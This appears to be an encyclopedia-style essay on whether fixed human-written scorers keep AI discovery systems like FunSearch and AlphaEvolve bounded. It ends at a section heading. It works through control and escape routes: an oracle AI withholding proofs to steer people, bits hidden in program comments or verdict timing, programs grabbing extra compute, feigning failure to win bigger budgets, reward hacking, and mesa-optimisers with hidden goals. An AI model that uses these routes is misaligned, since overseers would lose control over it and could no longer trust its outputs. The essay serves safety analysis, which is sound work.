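# Fixed human-written scoring functions as a safety boundary for automated mathematical discovery

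## How a discovery system works with a fixed scoring function

Automated mathematical discovery is the use of computer programs to find new mathematical objects, algorithms and proofs. Since 2023, several productive systems have paired a large language model, which writes possible solutions, with an ordinary program that grades them. People write the grading program before the search begins, and the system cannot alter it while the search runs. How much safety this provides depends on what the grading program does and doesn't control.

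### The discovery loop

The proposer is the language model that writes new solutions. Each solution it submits is called a candidate and can be a program, a construction or a proof. The scorer is the program that takes a candidate and returns a number or a pass/fail result. An archive stores the candidates that passed, with their scores, and a search rule decides which of them to give the proposer to build on.

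In each turn of the loop, the search rule draws a few good candidates from the archive and places them in a prompt. The proposer writes a variation on them. A computer runs the variation, the scorer grades the output, and the system either discards the candidate or adds it to the archive. After thousands or millions of turns, a person takes the candidate with the highest score from the archive.

The method suits problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. A language model produces many mistaken candidates, but these waste only computing time if the scoring function identifies them as mistaken.

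### A worked example: cap sets

The cap set problem shows what a scorer does. In two dimensions, the problem uses the nine points (a, b) whose coordinates are 0, 1 or 2, with coordinates added modulo 3, so that 1 + 2 = 0. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three distinct points sum to (0,0). This means that no three lie on a line, counting lines that wrap around the edges of the grid. The task is to find the largest cap set.

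A scorer for this problem checks every triple of points in the candidate set. It rejects the set if any triple sums to zero modulo 3, and otherwise returns the number of points. The set (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1) scores 4 because its four triples sum to (1,1), (1,2), (2,1) and (2,2), none of which is zero. If (2,2) is added, the scorer rejects the set because (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2) sum to (3,3), which is (0,0) modulo 3. Adding any of the other four unused points would also create a triple that sums to zero, and 4 is the maximum score in two dimensions.

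The problem becomes very hard with more coordinates. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to dimension 6. Dimension 8 has 6,561 points and far too many combinations to try one by one, but a computer can still check a proposed set very quickly.

### FunSearch

Google DeepMind (2023) announced FunSearch, short for "searching in the function space", on 14 December 2023. It searched for cap sets indirectly, by looking for programs that build them. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe the fixed skeleton program in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The skeleton gives every point a priority, sorts the points by priority, and goes down the list adding each point that does not complete a line. The proposer could rewrite only the short function that assigns the priorities.

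The search started from a function that gave every point a priority of zero. If the skeleton takes tied points in dictionary order, then in two dimensions it accepts (0,0) and (0,1), skips (0,2), accepts (1,0) and (1,1), and rejects all later points, which yields the four-point set above. In dimension 8, the same rule yields 2⁸ = 256 points, while the largest set built until then had 496. The search could improve on this result only by finding better priority functions.

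The proposer was Codey, a Google code-writing model, and it was a frozen model: its weights did not change during the search. Each prompt showed it two earlier priority functions, the weaker one first, and then the opening line of a third for it to complete. The search rule was more elaborate. It split the archive into separate populations, called islands, and chose one at random. Within the island it grouped programs that had identical scores on every test input, and chose group i with probability

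exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T),

where sᵢ is the group's score and T is a "temperature". A high temperature makes the choice nearly even, and a low one concentrates it on the best groups. T fell as an island filled up and then jumped back, so that the search alternated between exploring and exploiting. Within a group the rule favoured shorter programs. Every four hours it emptied the half of the islands whose best programs were weakest, and restarted each from the best program of a surviving island.

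FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in dimension 8, after roughly a million proposals per result. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. All the runs used the same scorer, and their results differed because of chance in the model's output and in the selection of programs. The preference for short programs also affected the results. Romera-Paredes and colleagues observed that the search tended towards symmetric solutions, which take less code to describe.

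People stayed involved between runs. On the related problem of finding recipes for combining small cap sets into large ones, the researchers read a successful program and noticed a symmetry they had not known about. They then restricted the next search to candidates with that symmetry. The result raised the proved lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets per dimension from 2.2180 before FunSearch to 2.2202, still far below the upper bound of 2.756.

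### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2025, uses the same loop as FunSearch but enlarges most of its parts. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines, needed a scorer that finished within 20 minutes on one processor, and required millions of proposals. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that evolves entire files of hundreds of lines, allows evaluations that run for hours on many machines, can pursue several scores at once, and needs only thousands of proposals. The user supplies a starting program and marks the blocks of code that the system may rewrite, which do not include the scoring function.

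The larger scope permits what Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, call search mode, in which each candidate is itself a search program. The program receives the best construction so far and a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds, and its score is the quality of the best object it finds in that time. One slow call to the language model can therefore produce a program that searches through millions of objects using little compute. Programs that make large gains tend to score best at first, and programs that fine-tune a nearly optimal object score best later. The winning programs are often hard to read, but mathematicians can still study the objects these programs find. In a separate "generalizer mode", the system looks for one program that works for every size of a problem and scores it on a range of sizes.

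In search mode, the evolved programs can have their own objective, separate from the scoring function. To find faster ways of multiplying matrices, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that minimise an error function, and some of its changes added new terms to that function. It did not change the scorer, which counted multiplications in the finished method after rounding each entry to an integer or half-integer so that numerical error could not pass for an exact answer. This search produced a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than repeated use of Strassen's 1969 algorithm requires.

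The broadest test of AlphaEvolve in mathematics covered 67 problems in analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, it improved slightly on the best known solution in 23, equalled it in 36 and fell short in the remaining eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the four mathematicians who ran the test, thought a specialist could have obtained any one of the results in a few months, whereas the team, mostly working outside its own specialities, needed a day or two. Commenting on the earlier white paper in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) called the range of problems within the system's reach "remarkably narrow". Georgiev and colleagues, who ran the 67-problem test, also advise against using it where progress needs a deep new idea.

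That was the situation in late 2025. By November 2026, mathematicians working with AI had solved hundreds of long-standing open problems in about three months, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open question in mathematics. He had found the proof with the company's Claude model.

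### Kinds of scorer

The cap set scorer is an exact test, meaning that a finite calculation settles whether a candidate has the required property. The research group Epoch AI has collected some unsolved problems with exact tests in its *FrontierMath* series of open problems. Nobody yet knows a solution to these problems, but a purpose-built program can check whether a proposed solution is correct. One of these problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a 668-by-668 array of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places.

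Other problems allow only a numerical approximation. A question in analysis may ask for the best function that is positive everywhere, but a computer can test positivity at only finitely many points, so a function that dips below zero between those points will pass. Even where an exact count is available, people may prefer a smoother score because it can register small improvements that the count would miss. For a problem about arranging cylinders so that every pair touches, Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between cylinders instead of counting the touching pairs, and the search went faster. The score used in a search can therefore differ from the quantity the mathematician cares about.

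A proof checker accepts only formal proofs in which every step follows from the axioms. The usual checker is the kernel of Lean, a programming language for mathematics. It can only pass or fail a proof. Romera-Paredes and colleagues therefore placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope in 2023, because a failed proof earned no partial score to improve on. Later systems work around this limit. AlphaProof Nexus, another Google DeepMind system, sends Lean's error reports back to the agents that write the proofs, and in its most complex version an evolutionary algorithm coordinates them. The Russian-language article *Агент Google DeepMind решил 9 открытых математических задач Эрдёша* (2026) reports that the system resolved 9 of 353 open problems associated with Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. A simpler agent that only alternated between writing and checking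 solved the same nine Erdős problems, at a higher cost on the hardest.

A proof checker certifies a proof of whatever statement it receives, even if that statement is not the one people had in mind. The reviewers of the Riemann proof therefore checked the statement separately. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, before separate checkers validated the proof. The reviewers also confirmed that the proof relied on no additional unproved assumptions, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof has 17 million lines of code, too many for any person to read through.

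A judge model is a language model used as a scorer. AlphaEvolve can use one to grade qualities that are hard to write into code, such as a program's simplicity. It can then use the grade alongside the other scores or to discard a candidate. A judge model is the weakest of these scorers because it is another fallible model. AlphaEvolve's users have seen both unreliable judge models and gaps in numerical tests lead to reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing what the scorer's author wanted.

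A single project may need several kinds of checking. In work on Kakeya sets over finite fields (sets that contain a line in every direction), AlphaEvolve's scorer measured candidate constructions on many prime numbers. The results were good evidence for a pattern but did not prove that it holds for all the relevant primes. Deep Think wrote proofs, and in one three-dimensional case AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In dimensions four and five, the arguments were too hard for AlphaProof, and the mathematicians checked them by hand.

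### What people fix

People may fix four parts of a discovery system, meaning that the system cannot change them during a run: the problem, the scorer, the search rule and the research direction, which is which questions to take up next and why. In FunSearch people fixed all four. AlphaEvolve loosens the search slightly, since the language model can optionally write instructions for its own prompts, which the system evolves alongside the solutions. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a future version might also choose its own search settings, which they describe as a step towards greater autonomy.

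A scorer that is fixed during a run may still change a lot between runs. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people who use AlphaEvolve, found that subject experts worked for many months to discover the hidden constraints and the rewards that would guide the system to valid solutions. Setting up one of the 67 mathematical problems took a few hours at most on average. The gap probably exists because many scientific questions, unlike a question about packing spheres, don't come with a measure of success. In the harder cases, the fixed scorer is the latest of several drafts, revised as people learned from earlier failures.

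### Three senses of "bounded"

To call such a system bounded can mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them need not support the others.

"Bounded results" means that the system accepts only valid results. For cap sets, this holds if the code that checks the triples is correct and the candidate cannot alter it. The property concerns only the scorer, and some kinds of scorer guarantee it more strongly than others.

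A search has bounded effects if its consequences stay inside the task. The scoring function does little to ensure this. A candidate program runs on a real computer before it is scored, so the FunSearch team ran generated code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can access. A correct result may also have consequences outside the task once people use it, as Google has done with AlphaEvolve's improvements to its data centres.

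A system has bounded aims if it pursues nothing beyond its task. A scorer that examines only finished candidates cannot establish this, because it depends on the proposer and the system built around it. Davis regards AlphaEvolve as no more an agent than a desk calculator. If he is right, its aims are bounded because it has none, which would be true even with a bad scorer.

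## The case that a fixed scoring function keeps the system bounded

If Davis is right that AlphaEvolve is no more an agent than a desk calculator, a fixed scorer might be all the protection needed. On this view, the search only looks for valid results, the scorer lets only those through, and people decide what to do with them. The two main arguments for this view are that a system built for a bounded task has no reason to pursue anything wider, and that a trusted checker would let almost nothing out even if the system were hostile.

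### Bounded tasks and services

The fullest argument from bounded tasks is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), which predates FunSearch by four years. Drexler expected advanced AI to develop as a growing collection of services, each performing some task for its users. He was responding to the common picture of a single agent that acts on the world to achieve its own goals. The online forum LessWrong defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results, using bounded resources, in bounded time.

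Drexler's standard example is translation. A translation system's task ends when the translation is finished. A much more intelligent system might use deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry to translate better, but its task would end at the same point.

The argument builds on two ideas from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent a system is places almost no restriction on what its final goal can be. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would find the same subgoals useful, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler argues that convergence applies only to agents whose final goals concern the future, so it does not follow, as people sometimes conclude, that any sufficiently intelligent system will seek power. The orthogonality thesis allows a very intelligent system to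 have a goal that is complete within seconds, and acquiring resources for such a goal would be wasted effort.

A task with a narrow subject can still be unbounded. Drexler recalls a remark by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky about playing the best possible game of chess. Turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery would serve that narrow goal. Similarly, a system told to find the largest cap set in dimension 8, whatever time and resources it takes, could use unlimited computing power. Asking it instead for the best program from a million proposals would limit how much it could use. The limits on time and resources therefore matter as much as the scoring function.

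Drexler also describes a case in which a fixed score gives no protection. Suppose a system learns by trial and error, can read and write anything on the internet, and aims to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts. The rule for counting the money never changes, but the system could profit by betting against a company and then crashing a power grid. Its score measures something in the world, so it can raise the score by changing the world. A cap set's score depends only on the points submitted, so a system searching for cap sets could not raise its score by changing anything else, short of tampering with the scorer.

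### From services to discovery systems

Drexler's account of automated engineering design nearly describes FunSearch. Its core is a loop that generates candidate designs, simulates them, scores them against objectives and constraints, and stores new designs in a library for later use. No component has the task of improving itself or bringing about some state of the world. For research on basic AI methods, he argues that people can set objectives and assess results from outside the loop, so it can run at full speed while remaining under their guidance. FunSearch's researchers did this when they read a successful program and restricted the next search.

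He also argues that stronger optimisation can make a system safer. Optimising a machine for one job tends to make it less capable of others, which is why a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. If the objective penalises computing time and side effects, a better-optimised system will have less spare capacity for off-task planning. In FunSearch, this argument fits the candidates better than the proposer. The search rule favoured short programs, which left a priority function little room to do anything except assign priorities. The proposer was under no such pressure, since Google had trained it for coding in general.

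Drexler's remarks on fixed functions apply more directly to the proposer. A trained translation model maps one string of text to another, and such a fixed function cannot negotiate or adapt to another system's purposes. FunSearch's frozen proposer was much like this. Only the archive carried information from one call to the next, and people could read the programs in it. The comparison is weaker for AlphaProof Nexus, whose agents revise their proofs in response to error reports.

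Drexler's 2026 essay *The Resource Frame* extends the case to current language models. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, so animal intelligence developed to serve survival. AI developers select parameters and designs for task performance, and training does not reward a model for continuing to exist. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when someone gives it a task or role. The philosopher Boudry similarly argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a language model will sit idle forever if nobody asks it anything.

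*The Resource Frame* acknowledges that language models learn from text by people who want to survive and gain power, and that the models can reproduce such behaviour when the context prompts it. Drexler thinks developers can modify these learned patterns more easily than they could a basic drive. He also argues that he needs only some designs that stay bounded to rebut the claim that all sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous. That is a fair answer, but it leaves open whether a particular discovery system is one of those designs.

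Drexler warned in 2019 that services could help people build dangerous agents and could empower malicious users. He thought that several services working together might begin to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and he called for further study of how to prevent this.

### Selection and control

The word "optimisation" covers both searching for a good object and steering events towards a goal. Abram Demski, who writes on the theory of AI agents, separates these in his 2019 essay *Selection vs Control*. A selection process tries many options, gets feedback on each and then outputs one. Trying a bad option does not make later ones worse, and only the final output matters. A control process gets a single attempt. For example, a heat-seeking missile flies one path, and every turn it makes affects which turns remain possible. A later essay, *Control vs Selection*, illustrates selection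 with a device that can teleport its user to any point in space and back, so the user can find a target by visiting places until one is right.

By this definition FunSearch is a selection process. It searched a space of programs, and a bad priority function wasted some computing time but did not make the next one worse. A system can steer the world only if it favours some futures over others. The cap set scorer compared sets of points, so any effect a program might have had on the world would not have raised its score. This is probably the most intuitive argument for the view that a fixed scorer is enough. It assumes that testing a candidate has no lasting consequences, which is one reason to run generated code in a sandbox.

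Demski also shows how selection and control combine. A chess program controls the course of a game by searching through possible moves, and engineers can train a robot's controller by testing many versions in a simulation. Natural selection produced animals. A selection process can therefore produce an agent, provided that agents score well. FunSearch left little room for this because its candidate programs were so short, and pursuing goals outside the task would not have made a cap set any larger. AlphaEvolve's longer programs have more room for complex behaviour, although in mathematics their score still depends only on the object they find.

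Control can also appear inside the search. Each evaluation takes computing time, so an efficient search has to choose carefully what to test next. Demski regards this choice as a kind of control aimed at finding a good option quickly. Some algorithms build a model of how scores vary across the options and could use it to plan a series of tests. FunSearch chose programs at random according to a formula, without planning. A proposer that planned its own experiments would be a controller inside a selection process, so calling it a harmless search would not fully describe it.

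Demski does not formally define the distinction between selection and control, and says he is still somewhat confused about it. He considers that they may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two kinds of system. A game-playing program looks like a selection process to someone studying its search, and like a controller to its opponent. Calling FunSearch a selection process therefore describes how it used its scorer, but does not by itself show that every system with a scorer is safe.

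### The provability oracle

These arguments all depend on what the proposer is like. The Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle is a thought experiment that tries to avoid trusting the proposer at all. People choose a statement and write it in formal language, and a powerful AI in a sealed environment tries to prove it from the axioms of Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for mathematics. A trusted checker outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. Thermite then destroys the checker, and nobody ever sees the proof.

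The thought experiment is a dialogue between an optimist and a sceptic. The optimist proposes a series of question-answering machines, including one in a sealed chamber on the Moon with only a radio link to Earth. The sceptic objects to each. Even a machine that gives a one-bit answer could do harm if people asked it which of two policies was better, since it could choose the one that led to a worse future and they could not tell. The sceptic accepts only the provability oracle as a design that might work. A sound checker can output 1 only when a valid proof exists, so the AI cannot make it approve a false answer.

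The sceptic then dismisses the oracle as useless for one purpose, protecting the world from other dangerous AI systems. Researchers working on that problem rarely know exactly which theorem they need, and they spend most of their effort formulating it. Letting the AI suggest theorems would help, but it would also give the AI many ways to influence what people build, so the argument for safety would no longer hold.

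The oracle would still have some use in pure mathematics. The optimist suggests asking it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable. At any time before November 2026, a verdict of 1, meaning provable, would have greatly interested mathematicians, though it would have taught them nothing about why the hypothesis is true.

A later proposal, the NP-oracle, applies the same design to a much larger class of problems. NP is the class of yes/no questions in which a computer can confirm any "yes" efficiently, given the right evidence, called a certificate. One such question is whether dimension 8 has a cap set of at least 512 points, and the certificate is such a set. The checker would test the 22,238,720 triples in a set of 512 points, output 1 if none summed to zero, and then discard the set.

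Mathematicians would then know that the set exists but would not have it. They could recover it with more yes/no questions. They would first find the length of the shortest certificate by asking whether there is one shorter than a given number of bits, for different numbers. They would then work out the certificate one bit at a time, starting by asking whether any certificate of that length begins with 0. This yields the first of the shortest certificates in dictionary order, so the AI cannot choose which one they receive.

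This procedure needs to confirm both "yes" and "no" answers, but a certificate can confirm only a "yes". The proposal therefore adds interactive proofs, in which the checker and the AI exchange messages and the checker uses random numbers that the AI cannot see. A theorem shows that such exchanges can settle any yes/no question that a computer could answer with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take an extremely long time. The checker can make its chance of error as small as people like. It is unclear how much extra computing the AI would need to take part.

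The AI could still refuse to answer. By withholding proofs it could find, it might lead people to ask different questions and eventually adopt a plan that suited it. The proposal treats this as a potentially fatal problem. One precaution is to decide in advance which question will follow each possible answer, but people might not be able to write a useful plan that far ahead.

### The width of the output channel

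The oracle's safety comes from limiting how much the AI can communicate. If a system has n possible outputs, its choice among them can carry at most log₂ n bits, so a pass/fail verdict carries at most 1 bit. If the statement has no proof, a sound checker can only return "fail", so the AI can't use the verdict to communicate anything.

The timing of a verdict can send extra information through the channel. If a "pass" could arrive at any of 1,023 distinguishable moments, or not at all, there would be 1,024 possible outcomes, or 10 bits. The NP-oracle proposal therefore recommends releasing every verdict after the same fixed wait.

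FunSearch returns a program as well as a score. The table shows how much information different outputs could carry in the search for cap sets in dimension 8, which has 6,561 points.

| Output | Possible values | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail verdict | 2 | 1 bit |
| Score from 0 to 6,561 | 6,562 | under 13 bits |
| Set of points, listed in a fixed order | 2^6,561 | 6,561 bits |
| Program of 1,000 characters, at 8 bits each | 2^8,000 | 8,000 bits |

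The scorer rejects most programs, but this only slightly reduces how much information an accepted program can carry. If it accepted only one in 2^100 (about 10^30) of all 8,000-bit programs, 2^7,900 would still be acceptable, and the choice among them could carry up to 7,900 bits. Much of a program has no effect on its score. For example, a 100-character comment could carry 800 bits without changing what the program does.

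Safety depends on how many of these bits the AI can choose. An oracle could also release 8,000 bits by answering 8,000 yes/no questions, but the mathematics determines each answer. If people stop asking at the first refusal, the AI can choose only which question to refuse, if any, which gives 8,001 possible outcomes, or just under 13 bits. In FunSearch, by contrast, the proposer and the search rule choose among all the programs that score well.

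Formal proofs can be far larger. Even at ten characters a line, the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis could carry 1.36 billion bits. A checker's verdict is a single bit, but Alpöge released the proof too.

A wide channel is dangerous only if the proposer has some reason to misuse it. The oracle's guarantee does not apply to FunSearch-style systems, so the case for their safety depends on Drexler's argument that the proposer's aims are bounded. People can reduce this dependence by narrowing the channel, for instance by publishing only the set of points, in a fixed order.

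They can also use several checkers. Drexler recommends a diverse group of critics, any one of which could expose a misleading answer. If two checkers each independently had a one-in-ten chance of containing an exploitable flaw, both would be flawed only one time in a hundred. Checkers that share code or assumptions would offer less protection, and it is hard to be sure that two checkers are independent.

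### Four premises

The view that a fixed scorer keeps a discovery system bounded in every sense needs four premises.

1. A high score means a real result. For the oracle, this requires a sound checker and a formal statement that says what people meant. Some of the scorers in use meet the condition less reliably.

2. The system's aims are no wider than the score. The oracle is designed to tolerate a proposer that violates this premise, but FunSearch-style systems depend on it. Bostrom's objection, that even a modest goal can give an agent reasons to acquire resources, challenges it directly.

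3. Correct results are harmless. A scorer does not test for this. Software vulnerabilities and broken ciphers are easy to verify once someone has found them, and the NP-oracle proposal lists both among the things its design could deliver.

4. People go on fixing the problem, the scorer and the research direction. Drexler expected them to keep strategic decisions because these are less urgent than tactical ones and have higher stakes. A system good enough to make excellent decisions could offer people excellent options to choose from. He also expected that defining new search spaces would depend on human insight "for some time to come". This premise is about how people will behave, and they may loosen the limits if doing so brings better results.

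## The case that a scoring function checks results but does not bound the search

A scoring function can be correct and unchangeable and still leave most of a system's behaviour unconstrained. People who hold this view agree that the cap set scorer accepts only cap sets. They object that it checks only one property of each candidate, while safety also depends on what a program does as it runs and on what kind of system wrote it.

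### Candidates with equal scores

Two programs for the two-dimensional cap set problem could both return the points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), even if one of them first copies the contents of a folder to a computer on the internet. The scorer receives only the list of points, so it would give both programs a score of 4.

This holds for any selection that depends only on the score. Suppose the proposer writes program A with probability p(A) and program B with probability p(B), and the system keeps a program with score s with probability k(s). If A and B have the same score, the odds of A to B among the programs it keeps are

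p(A)k(s) / p(B)k(s) = p(A) / p(B).

The scorer does not change the ratio between programs that receive the same score. If the proposer writes 99 harmless programs for every one that copies files, and all of them score 4, the system will keep them in that same ratio. A stricter threshold would lower k(s) equally for both kinds of program. A more reliable test for cap sets wouldn't help either, since both kinds return a real cap set.

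The search rule can change these odds. FunSearch's rule favoured the shorter of two programs with identical scores. Copying files takes extra code, so the rule would choose the second program less often, but it would also favour a short harmful program over a long harmless one. The search rule can also spread a side effect. If a program contains both a real improvement and an instruction to copy files, the proposer's next prompt will include both, and the proposer may reproduce them.

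The best reply is that people can limit side effects by other means. FunSearch discarded any program that exceeded its time or memory limits, however good its output might have been. In a sandbox with no network connection, an instruction to send files elsewhere would fail. These measures answer the practical worry well, but the scorer still doesn't bound the search, because the sandbox would give the same protection without it. People could also write a scorer that subtracts points for side effects, but it would penalize only those they had thought to measure.

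### Bostrom on powerful search

Bostrom discusses a similar problem in *Superintelligence* (2014), in response to proposals for "tool AI". *Superintelligence 16 Tool AIs*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, quotes Holden Karnofsky's 2012 case for such systems. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A tool works out which action would do best by some measure and describes it to the user, whereas an agent carries it out. In most modern software, programmers can separate the calculation from the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a system that only describes actions to deceive anyone.

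Bostrom replied that ordinary software is a poor model for a very capable system. Ordinary software often fails to do what its programmers intended, and people survive the failures because the software is weak. He considered an extreme case in which the programmer writes only a formal test of success and the system searches for anything that passes. He accepted that existing programs of this type behaved like tools, but argued that they would become dangerous once their search methods were powerful and general enough to amount to general intelligence.

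The solution itself could cause trouble by passing the test in a way nobody wanted. In an example Bostrom takes from biology, researchers bred flour beetles for small populations and succeeded. The beetles had fewer offspring and developed more slowly, but they also ate one another more often. Even a system that only reports its solution could cause harm if the user carries out a plan without noticing its flaws. *Tools versus agents* imagines a superintelligent tool that lists possible plans. One possible plan would cure all diseases, but a great many others would kill or lobotomise people, and the list might not include any of the good plans.

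How far this applies to mathematics depends on what a candidate can be. A candidate cap set is a set of points, and however strange it is, it does nothing until somebody uses it. The reading group's notes distinguish searching for a plan that would work from searching for a message that would persuade. If the score depends only on how well a plan would work, the system gains nothing by making the plan sound attractive. The cap set scorer has this advantage because it grades the points. A judge model grades how a candidate reads to it, so a persuasive candidate could score higher.

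The search itself could also cause trouble. A sophisticated search would plan its own work, including what data to gather and how to use its computers. Bostrom suggests that such a plan might begin with acquiring more computing power and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. Extra computers would not raise the score of a program that only lists points. But in AlphaEvolve's search mode, each program has a fixed time to search, so a program that spread its work across other machines could examine more objects and would probably score higher. Selecting by score would still favour programs that acquired more computing power, even though the scorer measures only the object.

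The natural reply is to limit the system's resources. A participant in the reading group suggested asking for a solution within a fixed energy budget, enforced by a circuit breaker, so that the system would have no energy to spare for plotting. Another participant objected that the system could pretend to fail on hard problems until people raised the budget. The first proposed demanding a random sample of the computation's records, which the system could not predict, but conceded that how well this would work for complex tasks was an open question.

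Enforcing a budget on AlphaEvolve's evolved programs is much easier, because the operating system can stop each one when its time runs out and confine it to certain processors. These programs are also far from general intelligence. Bostrom's warning applies more to the proposer, which is a general language model. He concluded that if powerful search is likely to produce agents by accident, it may be better to build an agent on purpose, with its goals in a known place where people can inspect them.

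### The circuits that picked up radio signals

*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes one of Bostrom's examples of an unexpected solution. In the experiment, an evolutionary algorithm designed electronic circuits and tested them on real hardware. Layzell wanted an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls at a steady rate, running at 25,000 cycles per second. Oscillators normally rely on a capacitor for timing, but he supplied only ten transistors and a grid of switches that could connect them. The algorithm searched for good switch settings.

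The scorer took 20 readings of each circuit's output over 2 milliseconds and calculated

a + k × (f_min / f_max) × (f_target − |f_target − f|),

where a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency, f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies measured, and k is a constant. The ratio rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket is largest when the frequency is on target. For outputs of 60 cycles per second or less, the score was a alone. In early trials Layzell had given credit only for oscillation, but transistors connected at random almost never oscillate, so the search had nothing to build on. He therefore decided to give credit for any strong output, even noise.

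Ten of the 20 runs produced working oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some circuits scored well without oscillating properly. An oscilloscope showed that their signals were weak and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. The metal tracks on the circuit board acted as an aerial, and the circuits amplified radio waves from nearby computers. These waves were steady enough during the 2 milliseconds of measurement to earn a good score.

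Bostrom says the radio circuit produced the oscillation that the researchers wanted, but Bird and Layzell report that it did not, so it shows a flawed scorer accepting a wrong result. The circuits that did oscillate are better evidence for Bostrom's point. They met the target, yet some stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%. In earlier experiments, Layzell had found circuits that worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because they used it as an electrical path to ground. The scorer measured only the output, not what the output depended on, so the search could use anything in the laboratory that affected the circuit.

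The best reply also comes from Bird and Layzell, who argue that evolving such a radio in a simulation would be practically impossible because a simulated circuit can respond only to influences the programmer has included. When they simulated the evolved oscillators with all the stray electrical effects they expected, the circuits did not oscillate.

Mathematical candidates are much closer to the simulated circuits than to the real ones. FunSearch's priority function takes a point and returns a number, and no physical effect can make a set with three points on a line into a cap set. But the program runs on a physical computer, which has a clock, memory and possibly files and a network connection. A sandbox blocks access to as many of these as possible, which makes the computer more like a simulation, but it protects people only from the routes that its designers knew to block.

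### Learned optimisation

The equal-score argument also applies to the proposer, because training a language model is a kind of selection. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally for outputs or plans that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is a search through possible values of its parameters. The trained network may resemble the bottle cap, with well-tuned rules and no search of its own, or it may itself be an optimiser, in which case the paper calls it a mesa-optimiser.

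Training chooses a network's parameters θ so that its behaviour π_θ maximises a base objective, O_base(π_θ), which people write. A network that is a mesa-optimiser chooses π_θ to maximise its own mesa-objective, O_mesa, which people cannot write directly. The mesa-objective affects the training score only through the network's behaviour, so two networks that behave identically in training get the same score even if their mesa-objectives differ.

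Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds. The base objective rewards the system when the lamp is on, and the button is the only way to turn it on. A system whose goal is to press the button and a system whose goal is light will both press it as often as they can, so training cannot distinguish them. If somebody later cut the wire to the lamp, only the first system would have a reason to keep pressing.

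A simple model in the same paper suggests when training would produce an optimiser. It measures optimisation in bits, one for each time a process halves the set of remaining options. Training has P bits to spend on a task with N situations, each of which needs different behaviour. It costs f(x) bits to build a network that can do x bits of searching in whatever situation it meets, and training divides the rest among the N situations. Each situation therefore gets

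(P − f(x))/N + x bits.

Suppose P is 1,000 and f(x) is 10x. With one situation, each bit of internal search uses up ten bits of tuning, so the best network does no searching. With 100 situations, tuning alone provides 10 bits for each situation, while a network built entirely for search provides 100. Under these assumptions, search is worthwhile when there are more than ten situations. Language models that write code for every purpose are used in many more than that.

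The paper also suggests that a preference for short programs favours optimisers. A method for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn through one large maze. This weakens Drexler's argument that optimising for a narrow task leaves little spare capacity, at least when shorter code is favoured. Time limits should have the opposite effect because internal search takes time. FunSearch applied both pressures to its candidates, and it is unclear which was stronger.

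Hubinger and colleagues suggest restricting the task and having people write the search procedure, so that the learned part supplies only an objective for it. FunSearch happens to follow these precautions in part. Its fixed skeleton chose the points, and the evolved function only ranked them. AlphaEvolve's search mode gives up the second precaution, since its candidates are themselves search programs. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish optimisers that people deliberately request from those that appear unasked. Even so, AlphaEvolve's scorer doesn't determine what objective an evolved program uses internally.

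The strongest reply to concerns about the proposer is to freeze the model's weights. Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute argues that a system can be good at a task without continuing to learn. If the weights are frozen, high scores cannot train the model towards new aims, however many it receives. Developers can also test the model beforehand, because the same weights will run throughout the search.

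But freezing a model preserves any unwanted aims it already has. Once training is over, a mesa-optimiser acts on its mesa-objective, and the base objective no longer influences it. The proposer also receives new prompts as the archive fills, and some may differ from any it was tested on. The 2019 paper gives theoretical reasons for concern but says that machine learning systems of the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. Only experiments on trained models can show how common such mesa-optimisers have become.

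### Outputs that people can check

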